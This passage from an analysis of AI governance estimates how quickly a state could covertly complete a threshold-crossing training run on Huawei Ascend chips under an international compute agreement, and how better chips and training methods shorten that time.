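| Nvidia's advantage | 5.8× | 11–17× | 6–9× |

Between late 2025 and late 2026, Nvidia's advantage grows by a factor of about two to three, yet the run on Huawei's chips becomes 12 days shorter. The danger from domestic Chinese chips therefore rises for an agreement with a fixed threshold, although an official who followed only Nvidia's advantage would conclude that it had fallen.

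By 2028, if the Ascend 970 meets its target, the same run would take 10 days. Finishing within 90 days would require about 11,000 970s, down from 41,000 950DTs. HBM shortages may keep Huawei from making many 970s, but a small covert project would need only a small share of the output.

Nvidia's progress matters if the violator wants to match the strongest models anywhere, which keep growing. Epoch AI calculated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would take about 53 years on 100,000 Ascend 970s. To finish it within 8.6 months, a state would need more than 7 million of the chips. No covert project could get close to that number, and a state that saw others doing runs this large would have little to gain from a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

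Under a working agreement, others are not racing ahead, so a violator needs only to pass the threshold.

Better training methods also shorten a covert run. If the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year for two years while Huawei moved from the 950DT to the 970, 100,000 chips could reach in about a day the level that takes 37 days in 2026. Better methods would cut the time by a factor of nine, and better chips would cut it by a further factor of four. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into training methods as well as the size of training runs.
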